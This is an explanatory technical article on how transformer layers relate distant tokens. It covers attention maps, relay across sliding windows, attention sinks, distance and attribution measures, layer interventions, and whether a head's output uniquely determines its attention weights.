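# Which transformer layers carry long-range dependencies, and whether a model's output determines its attention

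## What it means for a layer to carry a distant relation

A transformer is a neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and relates them to one another through attention, a form of weighted averaging. Nearly all large language models are transformers or close relatives of them. The network is a stack of layers, each of which refines the output of the layer below. The smaller version of BERT, which Google published in 2018, has twelve layers, and most current models have several dozen. To process some tokens correctly, the network has to use another token far away in the text. Researchers call this a long-range dependency, and they have long tried to find out which layers handle it.

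A short story contains the sentence "Anna put the letter in the drawer," then forty words about other things, then "She went back for it." A reader takes "it" to mean the letter. If every word is one token, "it" comes 48 tokens after "letter". A model that answers "the letter" when a user asks what Anna went back for must have connected the two words somewhere between its first layer and its last.

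### Inside one layer

For each token the model keeps a hidden state, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers that stands for that position after a given layer. DeLise and Cromelin (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, write the work of one layer as two additions, where xᵢ is the hidden state that enters the layer at position i:

x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attention(x₁, …, xᵢ)

xᵢ′ = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

The MLP is a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately, so only attention moves information between positions. The "xᵢ +" in the first line and its counterpart in the second are residual connections. Through them, the layer adds to the hidden state instead of replacing it, so information added by an early layer can persist to the last one.

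Each layer has several attention units, or heads, that work side by side. A head computes three vectors from every hidden state: a query, a key and a value. To find out how much "it" should draw on "letter", the head takes the dot product of the query of "it" and the key of "letter" and divides by the square root of the key size, d_k. It does the same for every other token that "it" may attend to. The softmax function turns this row of scores into positive numbers that sum to one, the attention weights, and the head's output for "it" is the average of the value vectors under those weights. *Attention Is All You Need (2017)*, the paper that introduced the transformer, gives the calculation for all tokens at once:

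output = softmax(QKᵀ/√d_k) V

The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values. The attention map is the table of weights, with one row per token. A model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer produces 1,024 attention maps for each text.

In a bidirectional model such as BERT, every token attends to all the others, both earlier and later. In a causal model, the usual kind for generating text, a mask sets the weight of every later token to zero. This affects where to look for the link between "it" and Anna's letter. In a causal model, the hidden state of "letter" cannot contain information about "it", which comes later, so the link has to form at "it" or at a later position, perhaps only where the model must name the object. In BERT, the link could form at either word.

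### Attending, moving information, and mattering to the answer

Someone who reports that layer 18 "handles" the link between "it" and "letter" may mean any of three things.

The weakest claim is that layer 18 attends far, meaning that some head in it gives "letter" a large weight in the row for "it". The attention map can establish this, but not that any information moved from "letter" to "it". Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that in a typical prompt almost 80% of the attention in Meta's Llama 405B goes to the first token, a marker that opens the text and has no content of its own. In one head of Google's Gemma 7B, they also found that the first token had the shortest value vector. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) likewise reports unusually small keys and values for the first token. A large weight on a tiny vector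 adds almost nothing to the average, so a head that attends mostly to the first token has little effect. Yet at position 10,000 in a text, its map shows most of the weight on a token 9,999 positions away. Also, in a long enough text, many different maps can give the same head output.

A stronger claim is that layer 18 moves information from the distant token. To test this, one can replace "letter" with "passport", run the model again, and compare the hidden states at "it" in the two runs. Barbero and colleagues ran a similar test on Gemma 7B, changing a single word, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracking the effect through the layers. A difference at the exit of layer 18 shows that the information has arrived by then, but it may have arrived in layer 5 and been carried forward by the residual connection. To show that layer 18 moved it, one must look at what that layer's attention step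 adds, or block the path from "letter" to "it" in that layer only and see how much of the difference disappears.

The claim most people care about is that the model's answer depends on layer 18 doing this, which can be tested by interfering with the layer and looking at the output. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) shows why this claim needs to be tested separately from the other two. The researchers gave Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B a list of eight pairs, such as mango=wood, and asked for the partner of one word. In layer 19, the final position normally puts 0.83 of its attention on the right entry. Switching off the token-mixing step in the three preceding layers cut that share to 0.06, but the model still got every answer right because later layers made up for the loss. In the smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B, which lacks this redundancy, removing the corresponding layers cut accuracy to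 0.13.

They then replaced the output of the same three layers, at the final position, with the output from a prompt that asked about a different word. The 9B model answered the other prompt's question in 99% of cases. So the model can do without these layers, but when they are active, their output determines which entry it retrieves. Removal and transplantation test different things, so a report that a layer "matters" is hard to judge without knowing which one the researchers used.

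### Relay

Information about the letter can reach "it" in more than one step. After the first layer, the hidden state at "drawer" may already include the fact that a letter went in. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) stress that above BERT's first layer, attention connects hidden states that each mix information from several words, although people usually draw it as lines between words. A head that attends from "it" to "drawer" may therefore be retrieving information about the letter.

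Suppose now that every layer limits each token to a window of 16 tokens, counting the token itself. No head can attend from "it" to "letter", 48 tokens back. But each layer can carry information forward by 15 positions, so four layers can carry it 60. Information that travels this way, through intermediate positions over several layers, arrives by relay. DeLise and Cromelin give the general rule that L layers, each with a window of W tokens, can reach back L(W − 1) positions. With a window of 512 tokens, 20 layers can reach back 20 × 511 = 10,220 positions, though no layer attends further back than 511.

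For the same reason, a distant token's influence can first become large in a late layer without that layer attending to the distant token. Suppose that swapping "letter" for "passport" has little effect on the hidden state at "it" until layer 18, where the effect becomes large. Layer 18 may have attended 48 tokens back, or only one token back to "for", whose hidden state had picked up information about the letter some layers earlier. The information may also have been weakly present at "it" already, and the MLP of layer 18 amplified it. *Near-Oracle KV Selection via Pre-hoc Sparsity for Long-Context Inference* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats relay as the normal case, in which nearby carrier tokens come to hold distant content and later layers don't need to scan the whole text again.

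L(W − 1) is only an upper limit on how far information can travel. *LT2 (2026)*, which proves the same formula, also estimates how far influence extends before it becomes negligible. It assumes that each layer keeps 95% of the old hidden state and mixes in 5% from attention, spread evenly over the window. Each hop then multiplies the surviving influence by 0.05, and less than 1% is left beyond about one and a half windows, however many layers there are. For a 512-token window, that is about 790 tokens, against a theoretical limit of 10,220. MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far* also concludes that useful reach is on the order of one window. However, evenly spread attention is a strong assumption, because a trained head can concentrate on the one relevant token. Later layers can also amplify a small component.

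*Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023) describes an open model with 32 layers and an attention window of 4,096 tokens, and gives its theoretical span as about 131,000 tokens. Kannekanti, Chavan and Sandilya (2026), in *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size*, hid a five-digit number in filler text and asked the model to repeat it. At distances around the window's edge, the model succeeded in all 72 trials with the number within 4,089 tokens of the end, and failed in all 62 with the number 4,098 or more tokens away. With the window switched off and the weights unchanged, it found the number at every distance tested in prompts of 8,000 tokens. The window's mask therefore caused the failures, and relay through the layers did not compensate for it.

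DeLise and Cromelin imposed a 512-token window on the instruction-tuned version of the same model and asked it to pick a secret code from four candidates. When the code was two positions past the window's edge, where the model could not attend to it directly, the model chose correctly in 97% of trials, compared with 25% for guessing. Meta's Muse Glimmer scored 100%, and the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 only 32%. Mistral averaged 54% when the code was 32 to 256 tokens past the edge, in trials with less than one window of filler between the code and the sentence that defined it.

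The two Mistral results conflict less than they seem to. Choosing the right one of four short answers takes much less information than writing out five digits, and relay may well preserve enough for the first task but not the second. This is a guess, because the window sizes and model versions also differ.

### Kinds of attention layer

Until a few years ago, one could assume that every layer used full softmax attention, which can reach every permitted token. Many recent models also include layer types that need less compute, so the mix of layers partly determines which ones can relate distant tokens.

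In a sliding-window layer, each token can attend only to the most recent W positions. Designers often keep the first few tokens of the text visible too, because models place unneeded attention on them and performance collapses when they fall outside the window (*Sliding-window beats linear attention (2026)*).

A linear-attention layer folds each token into a state of fixed size and reads from that state, instead of storing a growing list of past keys and values. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context? (2026)*, newer designs can also overwrite the state's old contents or let them decay. Such a layer can in principle carry information over any distance, but it has no softmax row to inspect, and the compression tends to lose exact details.

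A hybrid model has a few full attention layers among many linear ones. In Qwen3.5-9B, 8 of the 32 layers use full attention. *Shifting Mechanisms (2026)* reports one full attention layer for every nine linear layers in IBM's Granite-4.0-H 1B. It also describes a mixed model with no full attention layers, Google's RecurrentGemma 2B, which combines linear recurrence with attention windows of 2,048 tokens. In a hybrid, only the full attention layers can fetch a token directly from tens of thousands of positions back, but linear layers can help them find it. The three layers that Zeng and colleagues switched off and transplanted were linear, and they built the query that the next full attention layer used to find the right entry.

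A layer's position in the stack also matters. *InfiX-V1 (2026)* describes a model that uses full attention in its first layer and in one layer after every three sliding-window layers. Every windowed layer therefore receives hidden states that have already drawn on the whole preceding text, so an attention map that never extends beyond the window is little evidence of how far away the layer's information originated.

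### The tests in order

To find where a model ties "it" to "letter", an investigator would first rule out what the model's design makes impossible, then take measurements that need little compute, and leave interventions for last, when fewer candidates remain.

1. Write down the distance in tokens and the kind of every layer. This gives the list of layers in which a direct link is possible at all, and the least number of layers that a relay would need.

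2. Measure how far back each layer's attention goes, with the first token counted separately. The result is a profile of distance by layer. It describes the maps and leaves open whether information moved.

3. Check whether each head's output determines its attention map at this text length. Where it does not, compute a corrected map without the part that has no effect on the output. A long-distance link that disappears under the correction was weak evidence to begin with.

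4. Compare models that behave alike, for example two training runs that differ only in their random starting point. If their maps disagree about the layer, the pattern belongs to one set of weights and the task does not require it.

5. Limit long-range attention in one layer at a time and record the errors. A rise in errors shows that the intact model relied on that layer's access to distant tokens. No rise can mean that the layer was irrelevant or that others stood in for it, so the investigator should also limit layers in groups.

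6. Within the layers that remain, find the individual heads that fetch the distant token, since a small number of retrieval heads may do most of the work.

7. Train a probe, a small classifier, to tell from the hidden state at "it" whether the story had a letter or a passport. It yields the earliest layer at which that classifier can read the difference. The information may have come by any route, and the model may make no use of it.

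8. Swap activations between the two stories. Put the hidden state at "it" from the passport story into the letter story, at one layer after another, and ask what Anna went back for. Where the answer changes to "passport", the hidden state at "it" carries the reference in a form that the rest of the model uses. If the answer stays "letter" at every layer, the model probably takes the object from some other position, and the investigator has to repeat the swap there.

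## Measuring how far each layer reaches

Once an investigator knows what kind of layer each one is, the easiest next step is to measure how far each one reaches. Researchers have done this either by averaging the distances in each head's attention map or by using gradients to estimate how much each input token contributes to a hidden state. In 2019 the two methods gave similar results on two small models, with distant tokens mattering most in the deepest layers. Newer measurements support only part of this pattern, though people still repeat it as a rule of thumb.

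### Attention-weighted mean distance

Take a causal model and the text "Anna left early", with one token per word. In the row for "early", suppose that a head puts a weight of 0.5 on "Anna", 0.3 on "left" and 0.2 on "early" itself. These tokens are 2, 1 and 0 positions away, so the mean distance of the row is

0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.3 tokens

Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, computed this average for each head over a whole collection of sentences. If αᵢⱼ(x) is the weight that token i of sentence x puts on token j, the head's mean distance is

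D = [Σₓ Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢⱼ(x) · (i − j)] / [Σₓ Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢⱼ(x)]

The denominator is needed because Vig and Belinkov left out all attention to the first token of each sentence. A full row of weights sums to one, but the remaining weights sum to less. In the example, leaving out "Anna" reduces the numerator to 0.3 and the denominator to 0.5, so the mean distance drops from 1.3 to 0.6.

They applied the formula to GPT-2 small, a causal model from OpenAI with 12 layers of 12 heads, using 10,000 sentences from English Wikipedia. The mean distance was greatest in the deepest layers and shortest in layers 2 to 4 (counting from 0). Layers 0 and 1 had longer mean distances than layers 2 to 4 because many of their heads spread their weight widely over the sentence, which produces a fairly long mean distance without any link to a particular distant token. In a 28-token sentence, a head with even weights would have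 a mean distance of just under 7 tokens.

Mean attention distance varied widely between heads, even within one layer, with a standard deviation of 3.6 tokens. The head with the longest reach, averaging 14.2 tokens, was in layer 5, near the middle of the stack, although another layer had a higher average across its heads. This head attended mainly to individual words in repeated phrases.

Vig and Belinkov also measured how much of the attention connects words in a dependency relation, a direct grammatical link such as that between a verb and its subject. That share was highest in the middle layers, where attention spanned the shortest distances. The two results are hard to separate because most dependency relations are short. They spanned 3.89 tokens on average, and the chance of such a relation was 42% for adjacent tokens but 2% for tokens ten positions apart. The head whose attention best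 matched these relations attended to the previous token, whatever it was. A layer's high agreement with grammar may therefore reflect little more than a preference for nearby tokens.

The sentences averaged 27.7 tokens, so most were too short for a link as long as the 48-token one between "letter" and "it". The study compares short distances with somewhat longer ones inside single sentences, and Vig and Belinkov named longer texts as future work.

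### Hidden Token Attribution

Mean distance describes one attention step, so it doesn't count information that reaches a token through other tokens in earlier layers. Brunner and colleagues measured the accumulated effect across layers with Hidden Token Attribution, which estimates how strongly a hidden state would respond to a small change in each input token.

Let xᵢ be the input vector of token i, and eⱼˡ the hidden state at position j after layer l. The gradient ∂eⱼˡ/∂xᵢ holds the rate of change of every number in the hidden state with respect to every number in the input vector. Its L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squares, turns all these rates into a single size. Dividing by the total over all input tokens gives the contribution of token i:

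cᵢⱼˡ = ‖∂eⱼˡ/∂xᵢ‖₂ / Σₖ ‖∂eⱼˡ/∂xₖ‖₂

If the norms for a three-token text are 6, 3 and 1, the contributions are 60%, 30% and 10%. These contributions cover every route from the input to that hidden state, including relay and the residual connections. They estimate the effects of small changes, so they may be inaccurate for a large change such as replacing "letter" with "passport". A large contribution also doesn't mean that the model's answer depends on the token.

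Brunner and colleagues ran the 12-layer BERT-base on 408 sentence pairs from the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus, averaging 58 tokens per pair. They first measured how much of each hidden state comes from the input token at the same position. The median was 30.6% after layer 1, 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after the last layer. An equal split among 58 tokens would give each one 1.7%, so even after the last layer a token's own input contributed about six times an equal share.

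In the first three layers, a token's own input was always the largest single contributor. By layer 6, another token contributed more in 18% of cases, and in the last two layers this rose to 30%.

### Attending to a position is not attending to its word

These figures measure the mixing that makes lines between words in an attention map unreliable. Suppose a head in layer 7 of BERT puts most of its weight on the position of "drawer". The value vector at that position is computed from the hidden state after layer 6. Typically, only about 14% of that state's sensitivity is to the word "drawer", and the rest is to other words in the text.

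An extreme case is the classification token, which BERT's software places at the start of every input. It stands for no word, and BERT's classifications rely on the token's final hidden state. Brunner and colleagues found that this state draws mainly on the tokens around the separator between the two sentences, roughly 30 positions away. This is consistent with BERT's training, part of which was to judge whether the second sentence follows the first. If a head in a late layer attends to the classification token, its attention map shows a link to the beginning of the text, although much of the information in that token's hidden state comes from the middle.

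The mixing does not erase the original word. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map to recover each token's input vector from its hidden state. Among the tokens in the same text, they picked the one whose input vector was closest in angle to the map's output. At the last layer, this identified the right token 93% of the time.

The 93% is compatible with the median contribution of 10.7% because the two numbers measure different things. Picking one token out of about 58 takes little information, so a small trace of the token is enough if it points in a consistent direction. A word can therefore be reliably identified from its hidden state even when most of that state's content comes from elsewhere. The 93% is a good reason to keep naming positions after their words.

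### What the BERT result says about distance

To see where the rest of a hidden state comes from, Brunner and colleagues grouped the other tokens by distance: the first, second and third neighbours separately, the fourth and fifth together, the sixth to tenth, and the eleventh onward. The nearest neighbours contributed most in the early layers, and the most distant group in the deep ones. This result agrees with the trend in GPT-2, and later writers often cite it as evidence that late layers handle long-range dependencies.

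"Distant" here means eleven or more tokens away, which is often within the same sentence. By that standard, the letter in Anna's story is very far away, and almost all the tokens in a current model's 100,000-token context are distant.

The curves are also easy to misread. Brunner and colleagues scaled each group separately so that its values over all layers sum to one, so the curves show in which layer each group peaks but not which group contributes more. Suppose a model has only two layers. An adjacent token contributes 12% in the first and 6% in the second, while a distant token contributes 0.2% and then 0.6%. After scaling, the adjacent token's values are 67% and 33%, and the distant token's are 25% and 75%. In the second layer, the distant curve is more than twice as high as the adjacent one, although the adjacent token contributes ten times as much.

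Brunner and colleagues plotted total contributions by position for the first, middle and last layers. The closest neighbours contributed most in all three, and distant tokens contributed somewhat more in the later layers. They conclude that distant dependencies "become relevant only in the last layers", but the plots support a weaker claim, that the share from distant tokens is largest in those layers and still small.

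Relay alone could also produce a late peak. If every head in BERT attended only to adjacent positions, information from eleven positions away could not arrive before layer 11. Some BERT heads attend further, but the curve can't distinguish their effect from that of relay.

### How sinks inflate the distance

Models place unneeded attention on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. In BERT, the separator tokens are sinks too. In a long text, sinks can dominate the mean distance. Suppose a head at position 2,000 puts 0.6 of its weight on the first token and 0.4 on the previous one. Its raw mean distance is 0.6 × 1,999 + 0.4 × 1, or about 1,200 tokens, but its mean distance to tokens other than the first is 1.

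Sinks can also create a false trend across layers. In GPT-2 small, the first token received 57% of all attention on average and more than 97% in some heads, but little in the initial layers. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes the same pattern in large language models generally, with weak sinks in early layers and much stronger ones in middle and deep layers. In such a model, the raw distance rises with depth even if the rest of the attention reaches no further. This doesn't affect Vig and Belinkov's result, because they removed the first token, but it is worth checking whether other studies did the same.

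Not every model follows the survey's pattern. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) reports that sinks take 84% of the attention in layer 2 of Mistral 7B, compared with 35–39% in layers 0 and 13. A profile of that model that isn't corrected for sinks would show a spurious peak near the bottom of the stack. Sinks also differ between training runs. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* reports that sinks took 46%, 9% and 41% of the attention in three runs of one very small model, trained with the same data and schedule. This variation alone would probably make the runs' raw distances differ.

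Removing the first token doesn't always remove every attention sink. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes others that form in the middle layers of some models. In 500 mathematical reasoning texts, Qwen3-4B created about one per text, always in layer 16. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on output from its own reasoning model created almost twelve per text, most of them in layer 11. The two smallest Qwen3 models created none.

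Oskin therefore used a broader rule, excluding the first 64 positions, all newlines and any token that receives more than 5% of the attention in a window of text. A rule this broad could also discard real content, such as a name that recurs throughout the passage. *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* (2025) instead caps the distance, defining a windowed distance that measures how far back a token attends, up to a fixed limit. The cap prevents a sink thousands of positions away from dominating the average, but it also limits the influence of real links of that length.

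Brunner and colleagues computed "effective attention" for BERT by removing the part of the attention weights that has no effect on a head's output. They found that the middle layers' strong attention to separators disappears once this part is removed.

### Whether the trend holds in current models

*Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026) repeats the claim that lower layers of softmax transformers attend locally and that attention distance tends to grow with depth, citing Vig and Belinkov among others. Recent measurements show that heads differ greatly and that the heads best at fetching distant content are mostly in the middle and later layers, but they don't show a steady increase in reach from the first layer to the last.

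Oskin's census of Mistral 7B is the most direct test. It covers all 1,024 heads in 32 layers, on 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels. With the sinks excluded, about half of the remaining attention went to the current token and the 64 before it. Content words 65 or more tokens back received 18.4%, and function words at that distance, such as "the" and "of", received 17.3%. Distant content words received 18–19% in every group of layers, while the share for distant function words varied more, from 13% to 22%.

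By this measure, the deepest layers of Mistral 7B attend to distant content no more than the other layers do. But the census groups everything 65 or more tokens back into a single category. If attention moved from 100 to 1,500 tokens back as depth increased, that category's share would stay the same, while the mean distance would rise.

The flat average also hides differences in how useful the attention is. Oskin looked for heads whose distant attention helps predict the next word, using the rule "copy what followed the current word at the place this head attends to". Of the 16 best heads on each half of the novels, 13 were the same, and all 13 were in layers 15 to 22. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) likewise reports that almost all the heads that recall distant tokens are in the latter half of two 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 models.

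 The scores of individual heads in *Full Attention Strikes Back* stayed much the same from one document to the next.

At a much larger scale, *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) computed mean attention distances for Qwen3-235B on tasks such as web search and coding. In most layers, the majority of heads attended far back, with exceptions in the early layers and around layer 70. The full attention layers of Qwen3-Next, a hybrid model, showed the same pattern. Reach therefore seems to level off after the early layers rather than keep increasing with depth. But the calculation uses only the 128 tokens with the most attention, and the paper describes no step for removing attention sinks. If the first token was usually among the 128, it may account for much of the apparent reach.

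Reach does increase clearly with depth when the task requires one step after another. *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on short programs in which the model had to follow a chain from line to line. In layers 16 to 18, the model attended at most two lines back. In layers 19 to 22, it attended 3, 4, 6 and 7 lines back respectively, as each layer built on what earlier layers had linked. This growth covers seven layers and one kind of problem, so it may reflect the order of the steps more than a fixed division of labour between layers.

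Gao and colleagues argue that deeper layers need less reach if earlier layers have already relayed distant content to nearby tokens, which is nearly the opposite of the old rule. Their method for saving computation therefore narrows the attention window with depth, starting halfway through the layers.

Two studies of smaller models fit the older findings better. *Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention* (2025) compared the outputs of attention heads at different positions in a 128-token text. Similar outputs were widely scattered in the early layers, very close together in the middle layers and slightly further apart near the end. Vig and Belinkov's distances fall and recover similarly, although output similarity is not the same as attention. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) measured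 attention by distance in GPT-2, LLaMA and OPT models, without separating the layers. Attention fell steeply between distances of 5 and about 40–50 tokens, then levelled off. Models newer than BERT evidently still give most of their attention to local context.

The reach of individual heads may be more useful than any layer average for locating a long-range dependency. Yang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomy-of-Heads*, measured the mean distance of every head in Qwen2.5-7B on texts of 4,000 to 100,000 tokens. The same heads had the long distances at every length, so an investigator can identify them on a fairly short text and expect them to have the long distances on longer texts too.

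There is also some evidence that these heads matter to the model's performance. *Global Context Guidance for Diffusion Large Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in masked tokens over several passes instead of writing from left to right. It ranked the heads in each layer by how far they attend, then removed either the top or the bottom quarter. Removing the far-attending heads hurt performance much more, and the gap widened as the evidence moved further from the masked token.

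## Testing whether the output determines the attention map

For a given text, a trained model computes exactly one attention map in each head, but it is less clear what can be inferred from that map. Suppose a head puts 0.6 of its attention on "letter" in the row for "it". Someone who cites this number to explain the model's answer assumes that the answer would have changed if the attention had gone elsewhere. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, word the assumption as "had the AW [attention weights] been different, the prediction would have differed". If a very different row of weights gives the same head output, the assumption is false for that row, because everything after the head receives the same numbers.

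Brunner and colleagues call a head's attention weights identifiable, for a given input, if the head's output determines them uniquely. The value vectors are treated as known, so this means that no other set of weights would average them to the same output. The term comes from statistics, where the same problem arises with too few observations. If a researcher knows only that β₁ + β₂ = 10, β₁ and β₂ could be 4 and 6, or 9 and 1.

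The definition assumes that the investigator can see each head's output separately, but the next layer receives only the sum of their contributions. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) points out that infinitely many combinations of head outputs give the same sum. In DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, each layer has 128 heads that output 128 numbers each, according to *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025). The layer compresses these 16,384 numbers into a hidden state of 7,168, so its output can't determine what each head produced, let alone the attention maps. The rest of this section covers the easier case where the investigator has the head's own output.

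### Why many maps can give one output

Let A be the attention map of a text with d_s tokens. Let T be the matrix whose rows are the tokens' contributions to the head's output, which are their value vectors after the head's part of the layer's output matrix. The head's output is then AT. Each row of the output depends on only one row of A, so it is enough to look at a single row a, whose output is

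o = aT = Σⱼ aⱼTⱼ

Brunner and colleagues first work out how many rows of T can be independent of one another, a number known as the rank of T. T is the product of the hidden states, the matrix that turns them into value vectors of size d_v, and the output matrix. A product can't have a higher rank than any of its factors, so

rank(T) ≤ min(d_s, d_v)

With a value size of 64, the value vectors span at most 64 independent directions, however long the text is.

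When the text has more tokens than that, some rows of T are combinations of others. There are then changes ã to the row of weights for which ãT = 0. Adding such a change to a leaves the output as it was. These changes form the null space, and its dimension is the number of tokens minus the rank:

dim = d_s − rank(T) ≥ d_s − d_v

Most of these changes would break the rule that the weights sum to one. To preserve that sum, a change must itself sum to zero, which adds one more equation. Brunner and colleagues include this equation by appending a column of ones to T. The enlarged matrix has rank at most d_v + 1, so at least d_s − d_v − 1 directions remain.

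The new weights must also not be negative. Softmax makes every weight strictly positive, so each can fall at least slightly, and a small enough step in any of the remaining directions is admissible. The longest permitted step is

λ_max = min(aᵢ / |ãᵢ|), taken over the tokens whose weight falls

If a change lowers one weight of 0.3 by 0.1 and another of 0.02 by 0.04, the ratios of weight to decrease are 3 and 0.5, so at most half of the change can be applied before a weight becomes negative. Any smaller fraction also gives a valid row, so infinitely many rows give the same output. Naim and Asher also find that the weights cannot be identified from the head's output when d_s > d_v + 1.

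In BERT, with 512 tokens and a value size of 64, each row of the attention map has 511 degrees of freedom because its 512 weights sum to one. The output fixes 64 of these, leaving 447 free. At 128,000 tokens and a value size of 128, the output fixes 128 of 127,999, leaving 127,871 free.

In a causal model, the number of weights in a row depends on the token's position. The tenth token can attend to ten tokens, so its row has only ten weights. With a value size of 128, the formula does not imply any ambiguity in the first 129 rows of a text, or in any row of a sliding-window layer whose window is at most 129 tokens.

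*Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) includes a procedure that recovers the weights exactly at this limit. It gives a head of value size d an input of d + 1 tokens, chosen so that their value vectors are as independent as possible. If Z holds the value vectors and Y the outputs, then

A = [Y, 1][Z, 1]⁻¹

where 1 is a column of ones. The value vectors supply d equations per row, and the sum of the weights supplies the last one.

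In ordinary text, the value vectors may be less independent than their size allows. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, by Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), measured the rank of T in a one-layer model trained on IMDB film reviews. In the first head, with a value size of 64, the rank rose with the length of the review up to 64 tokens, then stayed there, as the theory predicts. But in a modified model with a value size of 512, the rank kept pace with review length only up to about 380 tokens. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that words that occur together have related vectors, so a longer text is more likely to contain a token whose vector is a combination of others. The formula therefore gives the least possible ambiguity, and an investigator should compute the actual rank of T.

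A row that puts nearly all its weight on one token can be an exception. The other weights are close to zero and can hardly fall, so any substantial change must take weight from that token. The output then stays the same only if the tokens that receive the weight have, on average, the same value vector as the token that loses it. This is impossible if the token losing weight has the longest value vector, because an average of vectors cannot be longer than the longest of them. It may be possible if that token has a very short value vector, as the first token often does, and the others point in many directions. The head's output may therefore be enough to identify sharp attention to a content word, but not equally sharp attention to an attention sink.

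### How far the weights can move

Counting free directions doesn't show how much any one weight can change. An invented head with three tokens and a value size of 1 makes the difference clear. From the farthest token to the current one, the values are 0, 2 and 1. Suppose the head computes the weights 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Its output is

0.2 × 0 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 1

The weights have 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 free direction. Moving along it gives the weights (0.2 + t, 0.2 + t, 0.6 − 2t), and the output is 1 for every t. The tokens are 2, 1 and 0 positions away, so the mean distance is 0.6 + 3t.

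| t | Farthest token | Middle token | Current token | Output | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |

Softmax can approach the first and last rows but not reach them, because it never gives a weight of exactly zero. The output alone doesn't show whether a head attends only to the current token or ignores it. The mean distance could be almost anything from 0 to 1.5.

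Now suppose the same head outputs 1.8. If b is the weight on the middle token, the current token's weight must be 1.8 − 2b and the farthest token's must be b − 0.8. Neither can be negative, so b lies between 0.8 and 0.9. The exact weights still can't be identified, but the head must have attended mainly to the middle token, and the mean distance must be between 0.8 and 1.1. An output of 2 would be possible only with a weight of 1 on the middle token.

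Ambiguity is therefore a matter of degree, and the investigator can calculate it for any token in a real text. The task is to find the smallest and the largest aⱼ for which

aT = o, Σᵢ aᵢ = 1, and aᵢ ≥ 0 for every i

This is a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem. For a text of 128,000 tokens and a value size of 128, it has 128,000 unknowns and 129 equations. The same method gives the permitted range of the mean distance, or of the total weight on tokens more than 1,000 positions back.

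The permitted range shows whether a head could have produced the same output with a different weight on a token. Suppose the actual weight on "letter" is 0.6 and the permitted range is 0.55 to 0.7. A weight of 0.1 would have changed the head's output, whatever the other weights were. If the range is 0 to 0.7, the head could have put no weight on "letter" and produced the same output by attending to other tokens. Even in the first case, the model's final answer might have stayed the same, because other heads or later layers can compensate for a change in one head's output.

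The linear program also shows that a head's output barely constrains how widely its attention is spread. By Carathéodory's theorem, any weighted average of 128-dimensional vectors is also a weighted average of at most 129 of them. A head that spreads its attention evenly over 128,000 tokens therefore has the same output as some attention map that puts all its weight on at most 129 of those tokens.

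The comparison should allow for rounding. Naim and Asher note that models compute with limited precision, so very small differences in the weights shouldn't be expected to affect a prediction. An investigator can therefore require aT to match o within a small tolerance instead of exactly, which widens every range. Naim and Asher, like Brunner and colleagues, then select a single map by projection, but the output doesn't determine which projection to use.

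### Whether queries and keys could produce the alternatives

All these alternatives are valid rows of weights, but a head has to compute its weights from queries and keys. Bhardwaj and colleagues objected that Brunner and colleagues had left out this constraint, and that the head may be unable to produce some of the alternatives.

The limit comes from the logits, the scores that go into softmax. They form the matrix QKᵀ/√d_k, whose rank can't exceed the key size d_k. The logarithms of an alternative map's weights give its logits up to a constant for each row, because adding a constant to a whole row doesn't change the softmax output. If no choice of these constants brings the rank down to d_k or below, no queries and keys of that size can produce the map.

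Bhardwaj and colleagues tested whether a head's output determines its attention map, using IMDB reviews of 66 to 128 tokens and keys and values of size 64. For each review, they constructed 1,000 alternative maps with the same head output. They added a random combination of null-space directions to every row and scaled the changes so that no weight became negative. Every resulting logit matrix had a rank above 64, the maximum possible with keys of size 64, so the head could not have produced any of these maps.

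The test shows that typical members of Brunner and colleagues' family cannot be produced, but it doesn't rule out exceptions. A random change to every row almost always gives a logit matrix of the highest possible rank. Any producible alternatives would be special cases that random sampling would miss, just as randomly chosen points in a room never lie exactly on a given sheet of paper.

Bhardwaj and colleagues proved that the objection fails when the raw logits serve as the weights, without softmax. They add null-space directions to d_k independent rows and rebuild the other rows as the same linear combinations of these as before, so the rank doesn't rise. For ordinary attention with softmax, they only postulate that the weights become more identifiable as the key size d_k decreases.

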